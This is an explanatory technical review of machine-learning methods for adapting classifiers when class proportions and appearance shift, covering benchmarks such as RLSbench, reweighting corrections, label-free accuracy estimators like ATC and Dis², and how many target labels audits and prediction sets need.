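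*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) raises the more general concern that learning the features and the weights together may leave the answer unidentifiable. The clinic's dusty autumn, when 10% of patients are ill, is an example. An encoder can merge two of the three signs (severe cough, mild cough and no cough), leaving one yes-or-no feature. As before, the estimated share of ill patients is 10% if that feature is a severe cough, 20% if it is any cough and 42% if it is a mild one. After reweighting, each feature matches the target exactly. Only the severe cough satisfies generalized label shift, because the dust causes only mild coughs, but the unlabelled data give no way to identify it as the right feature. The algorithm's training loss would be lowest for "any cough", which better separates the ill from the healthy when both classes have equal influence.

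Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching feature distributions after reweighting does imply generalized label shift if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in source and target. A developer can check this condition for the source but not for the target. In the example with two groups of cats and dogs, weights of 1.8 and 0.2 make the distributions match perfectly under either arrangement.

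### Conditional support alignment

A later method, *CASUAL* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2023), avoids estimating the class proportions by matching each class's support, the set of feature values that can occur, however rarely. It trains the encoder so that every target feature lies close to some source feature of the same class, and vice versa. A class can become ten times as common without changing its support, so this requirement doesn't conflict with label shift.

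Finding the supports of the target classes would require target labels. CASUAL instead uses the classifier's predictions, with added losses that encourage them to be confident and stable under small changes to the input. If the encoder has swapped cats and dogs, the predicted labels swap too, and the supports appear to match. The error bound behind the method also contains unobservable terms, including the error of the best joint classifier, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that these terms are small.

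Their experiments compare several of the repairs, following the protocol of RLSbench, a common test for adaptation methods. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes. The large shift is a Dirichlet shift with α = 0.5. This version of DANN includes simple corrections for class proportions.

| Method | USPS to MNIST, no added shift | Large shift | VisDA, no added shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
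| No adaptation | 73.9% | 73.8% | 55.6% | 55.1% |
| DANN, corrected | 96.2% | 72.3% | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| IWDAN | 97.5% | 73.3% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| Relaxed alignment | 87.4% | 85.2% | 72.8% | 62.5% |
| CASUAL | 98.0% | 88.3% | 74.3% | 63.2% |

The first row hardly changes, because a fixed classifier's accuracy within each class doesn't depend on how common the class is. The drops in the other rows therefore come from adaptation. For digits under the large shift, IWDAN did slightly worse than no adaptation, a much poorer result than in its original tests. Relaxed alignment lost less, but it had also gained less without the shift.

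CASUAL did best under the large shift, though its support alignment may not be the main reason. Without the two additional losses, it scored 84.9% on the digits, about the same as relaxed alignment. Under a milder shift (α = 1), support alignment alone scored 94.3% and relaxed alignment 89.4%, so matching the supports class by class seems to help there.

When classes overlap, matching supports may achieve nothing. In the clinic, ill and healthy patients can both have a severe cough, a mild one or none, in the source and the target. So the supports already match in every scenario, including the dusty autumn, but the doctor still doesn't know how many patients are ill.

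## RLSbench: testing adaptation methods when proportions and appearance both change

The papers on alignment differ in their datasets, how they change the class proportions and their rules for when to stop training, so their results are hard to compare. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 adaptation methods under the same conditions on 14 datasets, with changes in both the class proportions and the appearance of the classes. When the proportions changed a lot, most methods did worse than a source-only classifier, which is trained on source data and not adapted. A simple correction recovered much of the lost performance.

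### Relaxed label shift

In relaxed label shift, the class proportions may change in any way, while each class may change its appearance only a little:

max_y D(p_s(x|y), p_t(x|y)) ≤ ε.

D is some measure of the distance between two distributions, and ε is a small number. Garg and colleagues cite COVID-19 as a reason to relax the strict assumption. While the share of positive tests rose and fell, treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus also changed.

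The choice of D determines which changes count as small. One option is total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. In the dusty autumn it is about 0.08, because the share of healthy people who cough rises from 10% to 17.8%. Another option is the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which measures how far inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a new scanner makes every X-ray slightly brighter, this distance is small because each image moves only a short way. But total variation can be as high as 1 if none of the brighter images occurred before.

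If the distance is total variation, the definition also limits BBSE's error, because no flag rate can change by more than ε. If ε is 0.02, the cough rule's estimate is off by at most 2.9 points, as calculated earlier. However, Garg and colleagues don't measure ε for any of their datasets, and they note that small distances are hard to verify from finite samples. They instead use datasets that differ in ways that seem natural.

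### How the benchmark works

Eleven of the datasets contain images, one contains online comments and two contain tables. Here are some examples.

| Dataset | Source | Targets whose appearance differs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original photographs | Newly collected photographs; images with frost, pixelation or altered colours |
| Camelyon | Tissue images from three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
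| FMoW | Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years |
| DomainNet | Photographs | Paintings, sketches, clip art |
| Retiring Adults | Incomes in three US states, 2014 | The same states, 2015–2018 |

RLSbench has 56 pairs of source and target. In 13 of them, the target is held-out data from the source, so only the class proportions change and strict label shift holds.

The class proportions in these datasets hardly differ between source and target, so Garg and colleagues simulated a change by resampling the target. They drew its proportions from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter for each class is α times that class's original share. They tested five levels of shift (no added shift, and α = 10, 3, 1 and 0.5) with two draws at each level, which gives 560 source-target pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models and estimate that repeating everything would take about 70,000 hours on a single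 graphics processor.

A given α produces a more severe shift here than in the earlier experiments, because it is divided among the classes. With ten equally common classes, α = 1 here corresponds to α = 0.1 in the earlier experiments, and the largest class makes up about two thirds of the target on average. That average is 29% at α = 10 and about 78% at α = 0.5. With two equally common classes and α = 0.5, one class makes up more than 95% of the target in about half of all draws.

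If a benchmark uses target labels to choose a learning rate or decide when to stop training, its accuracies may be higher than a developer without those labels could reach. Garg and colleagues therefore tuned the learning rate and regularisation for the source-only classifier on held-out source data, and used the same values for every method. They took each method's own settings from its original paper. From each training run, they kept the model with the best accuracy on held-out source data. They used target labels only for the final evaluation, on a held-out 20% of the target data.

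### The methods

Alignment methods match features between source and target. Self-training methods train the model on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions for target inputs. Test-time methods adjust a small part of an already trained model.

| Family | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | DANN | Trains the encoder to make source and target features hard to tell apart |
| | CDANN | Like DANN, but the domain classifier also sees the predicted class probabilities |
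| | MCD | Trains two classifiers to disagree on the target, and the encoder to make them agree |
| | IW-DANN, IW-CDANN | Add estimated importance weights to DANN and CDANN |
| Self-training | PseudoLabel | Trains on target predictions above a confidence threshold |
| | FixMatch | Takes the label predicted for a lightly altered image and trains on a heavily altered version |
| | Noisy Student | Labels the whole target, trains a new model from scratch on source and target, then repeats |
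| | SENTRY | Makes the model more confident about an image if it gives most altered versions the same label, and less confident otherwise |
| Test-time | BN-adapt | Recalculates the averages and spreads used in batch normalisation from target data |
| | TENT | Also adjusts the batch normalisation parameters to make predictions more confident |
| | CORAL, DARE | Rescale the features to remove differences in their correlations |

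### What failed

Adaptation often helped when the class proportions changed little or not at all. When they changed more (α = 1 and 0.5), every method on the image datasets except Noisy Student often fell below the source-only classifier. The tabular datasets showed the same pattern. On the online comments, DANN and IW-DANN fell behind, but CDANN, IW-CDANN and PseudoLabel were less affected.

Earlier work had proved that alignment can fail in this way, but Garg and colleagues showed that the problem is much more widespread. It affects even BN-adapt, which never compares the source with the target. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the source has equally many of both, so the average is 0. If 90% of target images are cats, the average there is 0.8. Batch normalisation subtracts the average, so switching to target averages moves the boundary between the classes from 0 to 0.8.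 This is so close to the cats' value of 1 that a little noise is enough to make the classifier mistake a cat for a dog.

Self-training has a different weakness. If only 1% of the clinic's patients are ill, the cough rule still flags almost 11% of them as ill, and more than 90% of those flagged are healthy. A model trained on these pseudo-labels learns what illness looks like mostly from healthy patients.

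IW-DANN, IW-CDANN and SENTRY were designed for changing proportions, but they also often fell below the source-only classifier under severe shifts. On Office-Home, SENTRY classified 45.8% of clip art correctly without an added shift and 27.3% at α = 0.5, while FixMatch fell only from 41.5% to 39.4%. These figures come from a rerun with batches of 16 images, as in SENTRY's original paper. The main experiments used batches of 96, which lowered SENTRY's accuracy. The smaller batches improved FixMatch too, so the shared settings don't simply favour one of the two methods.

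### Balance, then reweight

The correction works with nearly any adaptation method:

1. Resample the source so that every class is equally common.
2. Predict the class of every target training input with the current model, and resample the target so that every predicted class is equally common.
3. Run the adaptation method for one pass over the resampled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.
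5. Estimate the true target proportions with the final classifier, held-out source data and target data that has not been resampled. Garg and colleagues mainly use RLLS, and also try MLLS.
6. Multiply the classifier's probabilities by these proportions and rescale them.

Steps 1 and 2 bring the source and target class proportions closer, so the adaptation method can deal mainly with differences in appearance. The last two steps then adjust the classifier to the target's real proportions.

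The balance in step 2 is only approximate, because it relies on predictions. In the original clinic example, 20% of the target patients are ill, including two thirds of the flagged patients and 5% of the others. If flagged and unflagged patients each make up half of the resampled target, 36% of its patients are ill. That is well below the 50% in the resampled source, but much closer to it than the original 20%.

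Both parts of this correction existed before Garg and colleagues used them, and SENTRY already balances its data. With unlimited data, balancing by resampling would have the same effect as the importance weights in IW-DANN and IW-CDANN. Garg and colleagues suggest that resampling works better in practice because weights lose their effect when large networks train for a long time, as Byrd and Lipton found, while resampling may not.

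### How much the correction helps

Under large shifts, the correction often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. Without a shift in proportions, it changed accuracy by less than 0.5 points. The table gives average accuracy on the eleven image datasets over all levels of shift.

| Method | Uncorrected | Reweighting only | Resampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9% | 69.0% | | |
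| BN-adapt | 69.7% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| TENT | 69.7% | 70.4% | 70.8% | 71.1% |
| DANN | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| CDANN | 71.4% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| FixMatch | 73.4% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| Noisy Student | 69.7% | 69.6% | 69.5% | 69.6% |

The average gains are at most 1.4 points because they include the mild shifts, where there is little to correct. Heavier data augmentation (training on randomly altered images) raised the source-only classifier from 66.0% to 68.9% without target data.

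The averages also combine very different results from individual datasets. On Camelyon, the correction raised TENT from 82.5% to 88.9%. On the satellite images in FMoW, it lowered CDANN from 60.8% to 55.2%, while the source-only classifier with reweighting had the best result in the comparison, 70.3%. Resampling caused the drop, since reweighting alone slightly improved CDANN. One possible reason is that some classes were nearly absent from the target. Step 2 gives every predicted class equal influence, even a class whose predicted members are all mistakes.

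No method was best everywhere. Garg and colleagues recommend FixMatch with both steps for images and CDANN with both steps for tables. For the online comments, they rank the source-only classifier with reweighting first. It averaged 89.1%, up from 86.8% without reweighting, though PseudoLabel with reweighting is slightly higher in their table, at 89.3%. The benchmark has only one language dataset, so these small differences are weak evidence about text in general.

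### When reweighting hurts

Reweighting slightly lowered the accuracy of BN-adapt, TENT and Noisy Student on images when the proportions changed little or not at all. The harm depended on how much the appearance had changed. Reweighting was harmless for these methods on Camelyon and on the newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs. On DomainNet, where photographs become sketches and paintings, it lowered the source-only classifier's average accuracy over all levels of shift from 50.5% to 48.2%.

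The methods for estimating proportions assume strict label shift, and Garg and colleagues have no theory of why the methods still help when that assumption fails. The clinic example may show why. Suppose 15% of healthy people now cough instead of 10%, and the doctor treats anyone whose estimated chance of illness is above 50%.

| Truly ill | BBSE estimate | Doctor's errors without reweighting | With reweighting |
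|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no shift) | 16% | 10% | 15.5% |
| 60% | 63% | 60% | 18% |

The change in appearance makes both estimates too high. When the true share is still 10%, reweighting corrects for a shift that didn't happen, and the doctor treats people who are probably healthy. When the true share has risen to 60%, the estimate is only slightly off, and using it is far better than assuming 10%. So reweighting helps when the real change in proportions is large compared with the error in the estimate.

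Averaging the classifier's probabilities estimated the class proportions more accurately than RLLS and MLLS when the shift was mild, but less accurately when it was severe. Adapted classifiers mostly gave better estimates than source-only ones on images, and on tabular data when the shift was severe. For the online comments, the source-only classifier gave better estimates.

### The effect of the stopping rule

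Garg and colleagues also used target accuracy to choose the stopping point, to see how much accuracy is lost without target labels. This raised accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 points on tables. For the online comments, the difference was about 2 points without the correction and negligible with it.

On the two tabular datasets, then, knowing when to stop training improved results more than choosing the right method. The uncorrected methods differed by less than 2 points on average on each dataset. A paper that uses target labels to pick the stopping point could easily report a gain of several points unrelated to its method.

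*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of choosing settings without target labels. The best was circular validation, which adapts a model to the target, uses its target predictions as labels to adapt back to the source, and checks how many source labels it recovers. This score had a correlation of 0.71 with true target accuracy. Three other scores, including one that rewards confident predictions, had correlations of 0.06 or less. Some methods did up to 10 points worse with even the best label-free score than with settings chosen using target labels.

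### How far to trust the results

RLSbench creates its shifts in proportions artificially, by resampling. This changes how common a class is without affecting what its members look like, so the two kinds of change are unrelated in the benchmark. In an epidemic, by contrast, a single new strain could cause both.

The most severe shifts may also exaggerate the failures and the gains. When one class makes up most of the target, accuracy depends mainly on that class. Each pair also has only two draws at each level, and some of the resampled test sets seem to be tiny. In the Office-Home rerun, SENTRY scored 83.3% and 87.5% on two severe shifts where FixMatch scored 100%, and one or two misclassified images could account for those gaps.

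The "limited" changes in appearance range from none to photographs becoming sketches. Since nobody measured ε, a developer can't look up whether the change in a new hospital's scans falls within the tested range. Garg and colleagues advise taking performance on any benchmark "with a grain of salt".

The models in RLSbench are also old by now. The image classifiers are modest-sized convolutional networks, and the comment classifier is DistilBERT, a small language model. BN-adapt and TENT rely on batch normalisation, which many newer image models don't have.

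### Do the findings hold for newer models?

Later studies confirm that adaptation can do serious harm when the mix of classes changes. The evidence for the correction is thinner.

Lalou and colleagues compared 20 simpler methods that don't train a deep network, simulating one type of shift at a time. When only the class proportions changed, the source-only classifier had 85% accuracy, methods that transform the source inputs to resemble the target had 57% to 73%, and reweighting methods had 83% to 86%. When the appearance of the classes changed instead, the source-only classifier had 66% accuracy, the transforming methods 76% to 82%, and the reweighting methods 64% to 71%. So the best methods for one type of shift can be useless or harmful for the other. Developers often don't know which type has occurred, and in that case Lalou and colleagues recommend simple linear transformations, which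 gave modest gains on real data with little risk of harm.

CLIP can classify images into named classes without training on labelled examples of those classes. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) tested methods that adapt CLIP to a batch of unlabelled images that contains only some of the listed classes. The table gives average accuracy on eleven datasets.

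| Method | All classes, whole dataset | 5–25 classes, batches of 1,000 | 1–4 classes, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| TransCLIP | 70.3% | 56.5% | 38.9% |
| ZLaP | 66.4% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| EM-Dirichlet | 29.5% | 64.4% | 68.5% |
| StatA | 69.9% | 69.7% | 70.4% |

TransCLIP and ZLaP improve accuracy when every class is present but greatly reduce it when most are missing. EM-Dirichlet, which favours solutions with few classes, helps when most classes are missing and lowers accuracy when all are present. Small batches explain part of the drop that TransCLIP and ZLaP show when classes are missing. With 5 to 25 classes present, TransCLIP had 56.5% accuracy on batches of 1,000 images and 42.7% on batches of 64.

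Zanella and colleagues' StatA improves on plain CLIP in all three columns without estimating the class proportions. It starts from CLIP's text description of each class and moves further from it when more images are assigned to that class. A class that seems to be missing therefore stays close to its text description.

*Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) tests recent test-time methods on a vision transformer with 1,000 classes, the most common of which is 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Only the proportions change, and each method changes accuracy by less than half a point. With so many classes, even the most common one makes up less than 0.5% of the images, so no class dominates the target as in RLSbench's severe shifts. The small changes therefore don't contradict the results above, but they do suggest that moderate imbalance is less harmful for these newer methods and models.

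Some evidence supports reweighting in newer models too. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, which applies the EM procedure to CLIP, reports better accuracy than competing methods across 14 datasets. It assumes, without testing, that CLIP's training data were varied enough to cover the target images, so that the class proportions are the main problem. Because the source proportions are unknown, it also assumes that all classes were equally common. *Bayesian Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2025) also updates CLIP's class proportions during deployment, along with its representation of each class, and criticises earlier methods for keeping the proportions fixed.

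Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested language models on five text datasets with simulated changes in class proportions. One of them, Jev, is a commercial model that gives a probability for each option the user lists. Jev has no known source proportions for a new task, so they used its average predictions on unlabelled development data instead. With these, the EM procedure lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. On the other three datasets the effect was not statistically significant. Recalibrating with labelled data from before the shift reduced the error much more. They did not change the text within each class, so they did not test relaxed label shift.

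Tests of adaptation still rarely include joint shifts, although *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes them as frequent in practice. Another survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), covers only covariate shift. Suitable data exist. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses two collections of chest X-rays that differ in scanners, patients and disease prevalence, so the shift occurs naturally. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations and adds a Dirichlet shift in species proportions. But these two papers study calibration and prediction sets, and none of the later studies described here tests RLSbench's full correction on a newer model while proportions and appearance both change.

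## Checking accuracy in the target and deciding when to collect labels

No benchmark can show how accurate one particular model is on one particular hospital's patients. Under exact label shift, a developer can calculate this from the estimated class proportions and the model's accuracy on each class in the source:

target accuracy = Σ_y p_t(y) · (source accuracy on class y).

For the clinic's corrected model, which flags everyone who coughs, this gives 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88%, compared with 80% for the uncorrected model, which flags nobody. A small error in the estimated share of ill patients barely changes this estimate, since the corrected model would still be 87.5% accurate if 25% were ill. With 1,000 held-out and 1,000 target patients, the standard error of the 88% is about 1.2 points, and nearly all of it comes from uncertainty in the two class-wise accuracies.

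If the label shift assumption fails, the calculation can give the wrong sign for the change in accuracy. In the dusty autumn, when only 10% of patients are ill, the corrected model's true accuracy is 82% and the uncorrected model's is 90%. The correction lowers accuracy by 8 points, but the formula gives a gain of 8.

### Average Thresholded Confidence

When label shift is doubtful, a developer can try to judge accuracy from the model's confidence. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, but a network calibrated on the source is seldom calibrated on a new distribution. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a different use of confidence, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*:

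1. Give each input a confidence score, such as its highest class probability.
2. On held-out source data, find the threshold for which the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy.
3. Use the share of target inputs above the same threshold as the estimate of target accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 90% of held-out X-rays correctly, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of all held-out X-rays. ATC then uses 0.7 as its threshold, and if only 75% of target X-rays exceed it, ATC estimates an accuracy of 75%. This estimate is accurate if the target has as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, as the held-out data does, even if the threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

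The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The third column shows the best of four earlier methods, including average confidence.

| Target data | Average confidence | Best earlier method | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
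| ImageNet, artificially corrupted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, same subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC was the best method in every row, but it was much less accurate when the target classes contained kinds of animal or object missing from the training images. An error of 18 points is too large for most deployment decisions.

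Little theory explains when ATC works. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that its estimate is exact in a simple problem with one reliable feature and one misleading one, when only the misleading feature's correlation with the class changes. If the reliable feature's range shrinks in the target, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### Why no estimator works for every shift

More generally, the same paper shows that without assumptions about the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable from the source distribution and the target inputs if and only if p_t(y|x) is. p_t(y|x) also determines the best classifier, which picks the most probable class for each input. So estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best one.

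To see why, suppose that two versions of p_t(y|x) both fit the data but differ on some inputs. With two classes, we can build a classifier that, on each of those inputs, picks the class that is less likely under the first version than under the second. Its error is higher under the first version, and we can't tell from the data which version is true.

In the clinic, flagging everyone who coughs is 88% accurate under label shift, 85% under covariate shift and 82% in the dusty autumn. The target inputs are the same in all three cases, so ATC must return the same estimate for each, and that estimate can match at most one of the three accuracies.

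Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves a related result, that a perfect method for calibration, for estimating class proportions or for predicting accuracy would also solve the other two problems. For example, a perfect method for predicting accuracy would reveal the share of ill patients, because that share equals the accuracy of a classifier that calls everyone ill.

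### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

The hardness theorem covers arbitrary classifiers, so an assumption about one particular classifier may be enough to limit its error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, state such an assumption. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed one on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. The discrepancy Δ is the critic's rate of disagreement on the target minus its rate on the source. For n source and m target examples, their bound, Dis², holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

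target error ≤ source error + Δ + √((n + 4m) · log(1/δ) / (2nm)).

With 1,000 examples of each kind and δ = 1%, the last term adds 10.7 percentage points. With 10,000 of each, it adds 3.4.

The bound assumes that the classifier's true error rises by no more than Δ between source and target. This is plausible because the critic is trained to make the classifier look inaccurate, while nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. But apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, and nobody can verify it without target labels.

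In the clinic, a critic that calls everyone healthy disagrees with the corrected model on 24% of target patients and 17% of source patients, so Δ is 7 points. The corrected model's source error is 11%, which gives a limit of 18% before the sampling term. Its true error is 12% under label shift and 18% in the dusty autumn, so the limit holds in both cases. For the uncorrected model, the limit is 10% + 7% = 17%, but the true error under label shift is 20%, so the limit fails. The theory assumes that every input has one true label, but patients with the same cough can be ill or healthy.

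Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, using the network's output scores as the critic's inputs. It held for 98.9% of the combinations of shift and training method that didn't use domain alignment, and for 75% of those that did. They had expected it to hold less often with alignment, because methods such as DANN remove the differences between source and target that allow the critic to disagree.

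In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) repeated most of these tests with a less pessimistic critic. Where source and target inputs overlap, the original critic has to both agree and disagree with the classifier on similar inputs, so they reduced the pressure to disagree there. The table gives each method's average distance from the true accuracy, in percentage points, and how often its estimate did not exceed the true accuracy.

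| Method | Distance, no alignment | Not overstated | Distance, aligned features | Not overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 8.3 | 20% |
| Dis² | 15.3 | 99% | 8.8 | 75% |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% | 7.4 | 73% |

ATC estimates accuracy rather than setting a limit on it, so we should expect it to be too high about half the time. It was too high in 71% of cases without alignment, by 8 points on average. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that ATC and similar methods overstate accuracy most when the true accuracy is low, which is when a warning would be most useful.

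Newer estimators have not clearly replaced ATC. In *ALSA* (2025), one version of a new method was off by 0.6 points on a new set of CIFAR-10 photographs, while ATC was off by 4.6. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, the new method was off by 7.3 points and ATC by 3.9. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimators are weak because they rely on the model being evaluated, and adds evidence from a second, more broadly trained model.

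Changes in class proportions can cause especially large errors in accuracy estimates. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, gave each predicted class its own ATC threshold, which lowered the average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points over 197 shifts in photographs and skin images. But when the target contained only the two classes rarest in training, the standard confidence methods were off by 27 points on average, and the class-specific versions by 22. The class-wise formula is better suited to this kind of change if each class still looks the same. For severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample.

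### What a small audit can settle

Labelling a random sample of target cases gives an estimate of the accuracy without any assumption about the shift. With 400 cases, the estimate is within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, however large the population. If the true accuracy is near 88%, the margin is about 3 points. An audit of this size would distinguish the clinic's predicted 88% from the dusty autumn's 82% about 93% of the time.

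The same labels also give the class proportions directly. Diagnosing about 250 randomly chosen patients would estimate the share who are ill as precisely as BBSE does from 1,000 unlabelled and 1,000 held-out patients. If diagnoses are cheap, relying on the label shift assumption may not be worthwhile. An audit is less precise about rare classes, though. If 20% of patients are ill, a sample of 400 contains about 80 ill patients, so the estimated share of ill patients that the model flags has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

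A smaller audit may be enough to choose between two explanations that unlabelled data can't separate. In the clinic, the false alarm rate among healthy patients is 10% under label shift and 18% in the dusty autumn. With labels for 100 healthy target patients, a test at the 5% level has a roughly 70% chance of detecting the higher rate. With 200, the chance is about 90%. The clinic doesn't know in advance who is healthy, so it would have to diagnose about 125 random patients to find 100 healthy ones, or about 250 to find 200.

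Checking for label shift takes fewer diagnoses if we diagnose only coughing patients. Under label shift 67% of them are ill, compared with 33% in the dusty autumn, so about 25 diagnoses can distinguish the two cases with 90% power. However, these diagnoses provide no information about ill patients who don't cough, so they can't replace a random audit.

Labels from ordinary operations are rarely a random sample. If the clinic follows up only the patients it flags, the corrected model will appear 67% accurate under label shift instead of 88%. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this kind of selection when source outcomes are known only for some people. Their method assumes covariate shift and assumes that the choice of whom to label depended only on recorded features. Neither assumption can be tested directly from the data, so choosing the audit cases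 at random is safer.

### How many labels prediction sets need

A model can do well on average and still fail on most examples of one class. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) used clip art to set one threshold for prediction sets, then applied it to photographs. The sets contained the true label for 98% of photographs overall, but for only 19% in the worst class.

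They prove that, without assumptions about the shift, labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data can't determine efficient prediction sets with guaranteed coverage for every class. Suppose that 10% of target X-rays are pneumonia cases with scores like those of pneumonia cases in the source data. Another 10% get very low pneumonia scores, and the data are consistent with either none or all of them being pneumonia. If all of them are, 90% coverage of pneumonia requires including that label for at least 80% of this second group. If none are, all those labels are unnecessary. Without target labels, a method can't distinguish the two cases, so it must include the labels anyway or risk missing the guarantee.

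Pure label shift is an exception, because thresholds set separately for each source class remain valid. In a simulation with 60 classes and intended coverage of 90%, the lowest coverage for any class was about 89%.

For other shifts, Han and colleagues set the thresholds from labelled target examples. To be 95% confident that every class has at least 90% coverage, their method needs at least 74 labels per class for 60 classes (4,440 in total) and 91 per class for 345 classes (31,395 in total). By the same formula, the clinic's two classes need 42 labels each. If a class has fewer labels than the minimum, the method includes it in every prediction set, which is safe but uninformative.

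These are minimums, and the resulting sets can be large. On recordings of 60 human actions, the sets were 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class, and 2.3 times as large with 149, as those from ordinary class-wise thresholds, which lack the joint guarantee. Even the ordinary thresholds needed about 42 target labels per class to cover the weakest tenth of classes better than source thresholds did.

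Rare classes further increase the number of labels needed. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, a random sample of 31,395 labels still left 59% of classes without a usable threshold. For a 90% chance of usable thresholds for all classes, the sample had to be large enough to contain about 137 examples of the rarest class on average.

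### When to trust, audit or retrain

1. Test the classifier's outputs for a change. If there is none, keep the original classifier, but still audit a random sample from time to time, because some harmful shifts leave the outputs unchanged.
2. If the outputs have changed, use the label shift correction without new labels only when there is an outside reason to expect label shift, the kernel residual test doesn't reject it, and mistakes are cheap to reverse.
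3. Otherwise, audit before relying on the correction. Start with the cases on which the possible explanations disagree most, such as the coughing patients, then label about 400 random cases. If a rare class matters, collect extra labels for it.
4. If the class-wise error rates match those from the source, keep the correction. If they have changed, measure the confusion matrix and calibration again on the target labels. In the dusty autumn, the new flag rates of 80% and 18% give the correct estimate of 10% ill.
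5. Retrain if accuracy is still too low or a new class has appeared, and keep some target labels aside to test the new model.

Retraining helps only if the inputs contain information that the old model didn't use. In the dusty autumn, no model that uses only the presence of a cough can be more than 90% accurate. One that also uses severity could reach 93% by flagging only severe coughs.
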